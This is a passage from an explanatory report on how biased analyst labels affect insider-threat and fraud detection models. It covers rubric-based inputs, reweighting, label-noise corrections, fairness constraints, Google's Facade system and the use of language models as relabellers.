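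These experiments tested how the labels affected trained models, which Quinn and Reibel did not do. But none used security alerts or insurance claims, and the tools for security teams described earlier, such as REFINE, learned from analysts' dispositions. The experiments therefore cannot show how much behaviour-anchored labels would improve a model that detects theft or fraud. The effect on such a model could be smaller than in the meal experiment if its facts come from access logs, or larger if they involve guesses about motive.

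#### Adjusting the combining rule

The form of the rule also affects how harsh the labels are. Suppose harmless cases have none of three facts, real breaches have all three, and labellers get each fact wrong 10% of the time, independently.

| Rule | Harmless cases labelled "breach" | Breaches labelled "no breach" |
|---|---|---|
| Any one fact is enough | 27% | 0.1% |
| All three facts are necessary | 0.1% | 27% |

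The codes in the experiment were of the first kind, so any tendency to report too many facts could add up across the three questions. The company's rule is of the second kind, but most of its harmless alerts probably satisfy some of the conditions, because software rarely raises an alert about nothing. If restricted files left the company and the employee had permission, the chance of a false "breach" label is about 8% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

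The company should therefore test a fixed rule before relying on it. It could compare the rule's labels with investigators' findings on a random sample of alerts. If the rule is too harsh, the company should change it for every alert in the next batch. Making exceptions for individual alerts would bring back the discretion the rule was meant to remove.

Analysts will sometimes see a good reason for an exception, and the company can learn from these cases without changing the label. After answering the factual questions, analysts could record whether they think the employee did wrong. If they disagree with a "breach" label mainly when the employee is a director, the company will have evidence of unequal leniency. If they disagree equally often in every department, the list of facts may be incomplete.

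### Facts that anyone can check can still be the wrong facts

Agreement between analysts is weak evidence that the company has chosen good questions. Suppose the company decides to count an ambiguous alert as a breach whenever it shows the late-login pattern, which is far more common in department A. Any two analysts reading the logs would agree, but they would label 1,800 of A's 2,000 ambiguous alerts "breach" and only 200 of B's, a wider gap than the analysts' own prejudice produced.

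INSA gives realistic examples of the same problem. An organisation may record travel to countries that worry its security staff, but employees with family in those countries will go there more often for innocent reasons. Arrest records are also easy to check, but they reflect racial disparities in arrests. Even if both kinds of record are accurate for every employee, they may reflect a person's background more than any threat that person poses.

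Some of the public systems described earlier had similar faults. The American tax authority recorded an error when a taxpayer did not answer its letters, and Rotterdam labelled people "yes fraud" if they broke a reporting rule by mistake. Unanswered letters and missed deadlines are observable, but they were not enough to establish error or fraud.

One way to catch this is to check how an innocent person could get the incriminating answer to each question, and whether that happens more often in one group. For example, if warehouse staff share computers, "the employee's account copied the files" does not show that the employee did. The question should then be reworded to require evidence of who was at the keyboard, or "cannot tell" should be allowed as an answer.

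#### The choice of behaviours

Companies tend to list behaviours their software already records. INSA describes an imaginary programme whose manager has plenty of network data but cannot easily use personnel files. The programme becomes good at spotting technical threats. Six months later, a former employee publishes documents he had printed and carried out of the building. His personnel file contained several warning signs, including disciplinary action and details of his resignation.

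Adding personnel files would bring its own risks, because a poor performance review may reflect a manager's dislike. But the example shows how a list can be biased without mentioning any group. If one department works mainly on computers and another mainly on paper, labellers using a list of digital behaviours will record more breaches in the first, even if theft is equally common in both.

People who distrust a department can also influence the list. They may propose memory sticks because salespeople use them, and never think of the private email accounts that directors use. The company should therefore start from the harm it wants to prevent and list what each department could do to cause it.

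#### The choice of people

Labelling rules apply only to the alerts that somebody opens. In the earlier example of sales and finance, uneven reviewing alone gave sales the worse record. Tying labels to observable behaviour would not have changed that, because there were no labelling errors to fix.

Tying labels to observable behaviour could even make the imbalance seem more justified. A manager who sees documented facts behind every breach in sales may be less inclined to ask how many alerts from finance nobody examined.

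#### The recording of unclear facts

An analyst's suspicion can also influence the answers to the factual questions. The manager's email asked for "the client folder", and an analyst has to decide whether that covers a subfolder of old contracts. An analyst who distrusts the employee may say no where another might say yes. Either way, the form will show a yes or no, which looks more objective than the label "suspicious" did.

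The company can narrow this gap by writing down how to treat common unclear cases, such as "permission for a folder includes its subfolders unless the email excludes them". It can also require analysts to attach the record that supports each answer, and have a second analyst answer the same questions without seeing the first analyst's answers. Frequent disagreement on a question suggests the question is too vague, although two analysts who share a suspicion may agree on the wrong answer.

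Name swaps can test for that if the company compares the answers to each question separately. If the answers about restricted files stay the same but those about permission change, the company will know to rewrite the question about permission. A single vague verdict would have shown only that the department's name affected the judgement, not which part of it.

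## Can the model be kept from using the bias in its labels?

Better labelling in future won't correct the years of dispositions the company already has. Relabelling them all would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train a fair model on biased labels. Some methods restrict the model's inputs, and others change how it learns from each label. Google has built an insider-threat detector that does not learn from verdicts at all.

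### Changing what the model sees

Isley and colleagues compared several ways of restricting a model's inputs, using their 1,112 applications to a master's programme. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then created biased labels by adding a random amount to each man's score and subtracting a random amount from each woman's. The average amount, b, ranged from 0 to 2.5 points, so the largest bias put men an average of five points ahead of equally good women. The researchers trained models on the biased scores, selected the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, and looked up their original scores.

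To measure a model's bias, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a fraternity. The bias is the average difference between the model's predictions for the two versions. Their formula breaks it into parts:

inherited bias = baseline bias + label gap × how far the inputs reveal the group

In symbols:

bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[B | man] − E[B | woman]) × E[π(male version) − π(female version)]

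Here ν is the best prediction of the biased scores from the model's inputs, and μ is the best prediction of the original scores from the same inputs. B is the amount that bias adds to an applicant's score, and π is the probability, given the inputs, that the applicant is a man. The last term is 1 if the changed details fully determine whether the inputs indicate a man or a woman, and 0 if they have no effect on this. The formula assumes that the size of the bias depends only on the applicant's gender.

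The same calculation works for the company's late-login pattern. Analysts label A's ambiguous alerts "breach" 40 percentage points more often than B's. An ambiguous alert has a 90% chance of coming from A if it shows the pattern and a 10% chance if it doesn't. With no baseline bias, a model that sees the pattern but not the department should inherit a gap of 0.40 × 0.80, or 32 points, which is the difference between its earlier estimates of 56% and 24%.

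The researchers first converted the text of the applications into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The last term of the formula was 0.91, and the baseline was −0.64 points, a slight advantage for women. With b at 2.5, the formula gives −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or about 3.9 points in men's favour. At that level the model selected almost no women, and the average original score of the people it selected had also fallen.

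#### Removing the clues

The obvious remedy is to make the last term smaller. The table shows how well a simple model could identify an applicant's gender from three kinds of input. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give 50%.

| Inputs | AUC for predicting gender |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the full text | 99.6% |
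| Embeddings after redaction | 81.3% |
| 396 rubric items | 61.7% |

Redaction replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they". The model could still often identify the applicant's gender, apparently from subtle patterns in the remaining text, so it could still learn some of the bias. A test that swaps names and pronouns will show no bias in such a model, however much bias it has learned from the rest of the text, because redaction removes the details that the test changes.

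Orthogonalisation adjusts the embeddings so that they no longer carry information about gender. If it works perfectly, any selection based on the embeddings must contain the same proportion of women as the applicant pool. This unfairly penalises women if they are better qualified on average than the men in the pool. In the experiment, orthogonalised models showed moderate bias and selected people with lower original scores than the rubric models did.

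Marginalisation leaves the embeddings alone and averages the predictions for the two versions of each application:

final prediction = w × prediction for male version + (1 − w) × prediction for female version

The weight w is the same for everyone, so changing an applicant's apparent gender no longer changes the result. But this also removed the model's slight baseline advantage for women, which probably reflected merit rather than prejudice. Isley and colleagues suspect that the model used gender as a proxy for relevant qualities missing from its inputs, as Amazon's hiring tool may have done. Once the researchers adjusted for the rubric items, the officers' original scores showed no significant gap between men and women. Marginalisation selected weaker applicants and fewer women than the rubric did.

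#### Starting from a list of relevant facts

To build the rubric, the researchers worked with admissions staff to list what matters in an application, instead of trying to remove what does not. Of the 396 items, 335 came from transcripts (such as grades in particular subjects), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and eight from CVs. A language model filled in the items for each application, and a simpler model then used them to predict the biased scores.

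The rubric models showed almost no bias at any level of b, and the groups they selected were the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. Their predictions matched the biased scores less closely than those of models that used the embeddings, but were closer to the original scores. This follows from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result that extra inputs can make a model worse when its labels are biased. If the rubric covers nearly everything the officers considered, the embeddings add little information about the original score. They do add information about gender, which helps only to predict the bias. The company might likewise give a model data on whether files were restricted and whether anyone had approved the transfer, but not the analysts' free-text notes.

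The test favoured the rubric, though. The researchers based the rubric on the officers' scoring guide, revised it when early models disagreed with the officers, and then treated the officers' scores as correct. They partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with the first-year quantitative grades of students who enrolled in 2024. The rubric models again selected better students than the embedding models. Still, all the evidence comes from one programme, and the researchers added the bias themselves.

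A rubric also cannot stop bias that rewards or punishes something on the list. When the researchers gave an advantage to business, economics and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the rubric models learned to favour those subjects. Swapping applicants' apparent gender still revealed almost no bias. But as the advantage grew, the quality of the group the rubric models selected fell, eventually below that of the group the embedding models selected. If the company's analysts are too quick to label late transfers suspicious, a model whose list includes the time of day will learn to do the same.

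### Changing how much each label counts

Another approach keeps the inputs and corrects the labels' influence during training. Each correction depends on an assumption about how the labels went wrong.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes that the true labels are fair by some definition, for instance that both departments have the same share of breaches. It also assumes that labellers tried to be accurate, so the biased labels differ from the true ones only as much as their degree of unfairness requires. Under these assumptions, giving some examples more weight in training is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a slightly different mix of cases.

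The method starts with equal weights and trains a model. If the model predicts too many breaches in one department, the method reduces the weight of that department's "breach" labels, increases the weight of its "harmless" labels, and trains again. It repeats this until the departments' predicted rates match. For the ambiguous alerts in the running example, it would end up roughly here:

| Department and label | Alerts | Weight of each | Weighted total |
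|---|---|---|---|
| A, "breach" | 1,200 | 0.29 | 348 |
| A, "harmless" | 800 | 0.71 | 568 |
| B, "breach" | 400 | 0.71 | 284 |
| B, "harmless" | 1,600 | 0.29 | 464 |

"Breach" now makes up 38% of the weighted total in both departments, so knowing the department no longer helps the model. At a cutoff of 50%, it flags no ambiguous alerts and is right about 96% of all alerts, the same as the behaviour-only model.

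But the true rate is 20%, not 38%. The method looks for the smallest departure from the truth that could explain the gap, which is that analysts were too harsh on A and too lenient on B, so it settles on a rate between the two. In fact, the analysts' labels had the right overall rate for B. The result would be much worse if the departments really differed. If 1,200 of A's ambiguous alerts were breaches and the analysts had labelled them correctly, the same weights would make the model dismiss all 1,200. Amsterdam took a similar risk when it reweighted its welfare data by nationality without a reliable record of who deserved investigation.

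Jiang and Nachum tested the method on handwritten digits after changing the labels of 20% of the training images to "2". An uncorrected model classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.2% for the reweighted model and 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. However, the researchers gave the method the correct proportion of twos, 10%, and the company has no such figure for breaches. Their tests on data about people, such as income and reoffending, had no separate record of the truth, so they could show that predictions became more equal but not more correct.

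#### Correcting for known error rates

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, do not assume that the groups are equal. They assume instead that labellers make errors at a fixed rate for each group. Let ε⁺ be the share of a department's real breaches that analysts label "harmless", and ε⁻ the share of its harmless alerts that they label "breach". The method changes the penalty a model receives for its prediction on each example. For an alert labelled "breach", the new penalty is:

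[(1 − ε⁻) × penalty if it is a breach − ε⁺ × penalty if it is harmless] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

A matching formula covers alerts labelled "harmless". Averaged over the labelling errors, the new penalties equal those the model would have received with the true labels. The best estimate for a set of similar alerts therefore becomes:

(share labelled "breach" − ε⁻) / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

Suppose analysts recognise every real breach among A's ambiguous alerts but mislabel half of the harmless ones as breaches. The formula converts the 60% breach rate in the labels to (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 20%, which is the true rate.

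The method assumes that errors depend only on the department and the true answer, so that a clear case is as likely to be mislabelled as an ambiguous one. But the company's analysts make mistakes only on ambiguous alerts. If their labels for these are unrelated to the truth, they wrongly accuse 960 of A's 8,600 harmless alerts (11.2%) and dismiss 160 of its 1,400 breaches (11.4%). These error rates are correct averages, but with them the formula estimates that (0.60 − 0.112) / 0.774, or 63%, of A's ambiguous alerts are breaches, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

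The company would also have to estimate the error rates. Wang and colleagues do this by counting the examples for which a model confidently predicts a different label, much as Parikh and colleagues did with images. In the running example, this method would find none of the analysts' errors, so it would estimate error rates of zero and the correction would change nothing. Investigating a random sample of alerts would give better estimates, but the company would need separate estimates for clear and ambiguous alerts.

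The researchers tested the method on five datasets by flipping labels at random, so their assumption held by design. On census data about income, a model trained on the corrupted labels with an ordinary fairness rule had a gap of 8.4 percentage points between its error rates for men and women. With the correction and estimated error rates, the gap fell to 1.4 points. Accuracy was about 76% in both cases.

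### When does a fairness rule recover the right answer?

Under a fairness rule, training finds the most accurate model among those that don't treat groups too differently by some measure. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this can improve accuracy when the labels are biased, although people often expect it to reduce accuracy.

They considered a rule called equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of good candidates in each group. Suppose labellers wrongly mark a share ν of one group's good candidates as bad. Let r be that group's share of the data, and η the share of people whom even the best classifier gets wrong. The most accurate model by the biased labels that obeys the rule is also the best classifier for the true labels if:

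(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

For example, suppose the disadvantaged group makes up 25% of the data, the best classifier is wrong about 10% of people, and labellers give 60% of the group's good candidates a "bad" label. Only 36% of the group members whom the best classifier would accept then have a "good" label (0.9 × 0.4), so ordinary training would reject them all. Under the rule, rejecting them all would mean rejecting everyone in the larger group too, and the model would lose far too much accuracy. The left-hand side is 0.53, so training under the rule finds the best classifier.

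The larger group can do this only if it is large enough and its own labels are informative. If the disadvantaged group made up 80% of the data and the best classifier were wrong about 30% of people, the left-hand side would be −0.27. The rule would then produce a model that rejects everyone in both groups.

The proof assumes that the other group's labels are correct, that both groups have the same share of good candidates, and that the best classifier is equally accurate for both. It also assumes that labellers' only mistake is to mark down good candidates, and that they do so at random. Blum and Stangl allow for good or bad candidates who are missing from the data, which adds a second condition. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that recovery is impossible in this setting if the conditions fail. It also shows that recovery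 is still possible when some cases are harder to predict than others, up to a limit. In a more general version of the result, the best classifier still has to satisfy the fairness rule on the true data.

#### Choosing the wrong rule

The direction of the errors determines which rule can help. The company's analysts wrongly label some of A's harmless alerts "breach", so a harmless alert corresponds to the good candidate. Suppose the company requires a model to clear the same share of the alerts labelled "harmless" in each department. The behaviour-only model passes because it clears all of them. The model that uses the department fails because it clears all of B's but only 7,000 of A's 7,800. Under this rule, training produces the behaviour-only model, which is the right choice here.

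Requiring a model to catch the same share of the alerts labelled "breach" in A and B would rule out the behaviour-only model, which catches 45% of them in A and 71% in B. The model that best fits the labels under this rule would flag about 48% of A's ambiguous alerts and none of B's.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a badly chosen rule hurts the group whose labels are correct. Labellers wrongly mark 70% of one group's negative cases as positive, and the rule requires the model to find the same share of positives in each group. Accuracy for the correctly labelled group falls from 100% to 50%.

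Applying both rules at once, a standard called equalised odds, does not solve the problem. When only one group's labels contain this kind of error, the best classifier violates equalised odds on the biased labels, so training under that standard cannot choose it. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) confirmed this in a simulation, where a correction based on equalised odds failed to recover the best classifier.

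Even the right rule fails if the groups really differ. If most of A's ambiguous alerts were breaches, requiring equal clearance would again favour the behaviour-only model, which dismisses all of those alerts. The company cannot learn from reweighting or a fairness rule whether the groups differ in this way.

### Learning without verdicts

Since 2018, Google has looked for insider threats among its staff with Facade, a system that uses no analysts' verdicts. It detects unusual access to documents, database tables and internal websites (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024).

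Facade learns from a year of logged accesses, almost all of which its designers assume are innocent. Each record pairs a resource, such as a document, with a person's working context. To create examples of suspicious access, the system randomly matches resources with the contexts of people who did not open them. It learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, and gives high scores to real accesses that look like mismatches.

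The designers proved that, under ideal conditions, this ranks accesses by a quantity called lift, with the lowest lift the most suspicious:

lift = P(resource | context) / P(resource)

Suppose payroll files account for 0.1% of all accesses in a company, but 20% of accesses by payroll clerks and 0.001% of accesses by engineers. The clerks' lift is 200, so opening a payroll file looks normal for them, while the engineers' lift is 0.01, so the same action looks suspicious. Lift gives the model the context an analyst needs to judge a payroll clerk's alert fairly.

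#### Which personal details it uses

The context includes a person's job type, roughly how long they have worked at Google, and whom they work with, which Facade infers from meetings, code reviews, and shared managers and cost centres. It leaves out the person's identity, and the designers also exclude private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing. Facade represents a resource by the people who have opened it before and does not use its contents.

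These details still largely reveal someone's department, so Facade receives identity-linked signals, but it has no accusations to connect them with. A department that analysts distrust looks no worse in the access logs than any other unless its members open unusual files.

Kantchelian and colleagues say they check that certain categories of employees are not over-represented among the final detections. They do not name the categories or give figures, so outsiders cannot judge how well the check works.

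#### Why unusual people may still be flagged

Lift compares each action with what is normal for a person in that context, so in theory an unusual job does not make someone look suspicious. But the proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can learn a separate score for every combination of action and context. When only one person does a job, a real system has little data from which to learn what is normal for it. For example, a translator who works briefly with every team may keep opening files that none of their usual colleagues have touched.

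A later step may add to the problem. Facade discards a suspicious access if someone with similar colleagues opened a similar resource at about the same time, since the two probably shared a business reason. In tests, this cut false alarms for internal web requests by a factor of more than 20 at the strictest settings. This step cannot help someone with no close counterparts, so they will probably be flagged more often than equally innocent people in large teams. The designers did not report testing this.

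Unusual behaviour is also not the same as wrongdoing. Facade cannot detect employees who misuse files they normally work with, such as a payroll clerk who looks up a neighbour's salary. Misconduct that is common in the training data can also look normal to the system. When the researchers added 256 copies of simulated attacks to the training data as innocent events, the system became worse than chance at finding those attacks.

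In the main test, 15 employees spent two weeks trying to find sensitive information outside their usual work. If analysts had investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, Facade would have caught three or four of the 15. That is useful in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but Facade would have missed the other 11 or 12.

Analysts still have to decide what each detection means, and they may be quicker to assume wrongdoing when the person works in a distrusted department. If the company later trains a second model on those decisions to reduce false alarms, it will reintroduce label bias.

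### Are language models less biased labellers?

The company could also use a language model to relabel its old alerts. The model has not been exposed to office gossip about department A, and if it labels each alert separately, last week's theft cannot affect its labels. But language models are trained on human writing and often on human ratings, so the model may have biases of its own.

Isley and colleagues tested whether a language model showed gender bias when filling in their rubric. They gave it the male and female versions of the applicants' essays, CVs and recommendation letters, then compared its answers. Most of the average differences were close to zero, although some items showed a detectable shift. Many rubric items are factual, such as how long someone worked in a particular sector, which leaves little room for bias. Others, such as how strongly a referee supports the applicant,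 require more judgement. They did not repeat the test with a different language model, and a model asked directly whether someone deserves a place might behave differently.

Other researchers vary the identity of the labeller instead. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) sets out such a test for 17 language models, using 5,000 Bangla texts. Each model is told that it is a female annotator of hate speech, then that it is a male one, to see whether its label changes. A change is evidence that the assigned identity affects the model's judgement. The study also treats an unchanged label as a sign that the model is unbiased, but a model that calls every comment by a certain group hateful would also give the same label in both roles.

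A more relevant danger for the company is that a language model may be sensitive to judgemental wording, as Huang and colleagues found with medical notes. If the company gives the model its analysts' old notes, the model may repeat their suspicion in new labels that look independent. It would be safer to provide the access logs and approval records and ask factual questions, such as whether anyone had approved the transfer.

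Language models make name swaps easier. A human analyst may recognise an alert they have already seen under another department's name, but a language model can label each version without seeing the other. The company could therefore test every alert instead of a small sample. It could also average the answers for the two versions, although this would have the same weaknesses as marginalisation.

A model's errors may be harder to average out than an analyst's. Analysts have different grudges, some of which cancel out across a team, whereas one language model would apply the same bias to every alert. Taking a majority vote of nine answers from that model would not remove the bias, and using several different models would help only if they do not share it. The company should therefore have investigators check a random sample of the model's labels in each department, as it would for its analysts.
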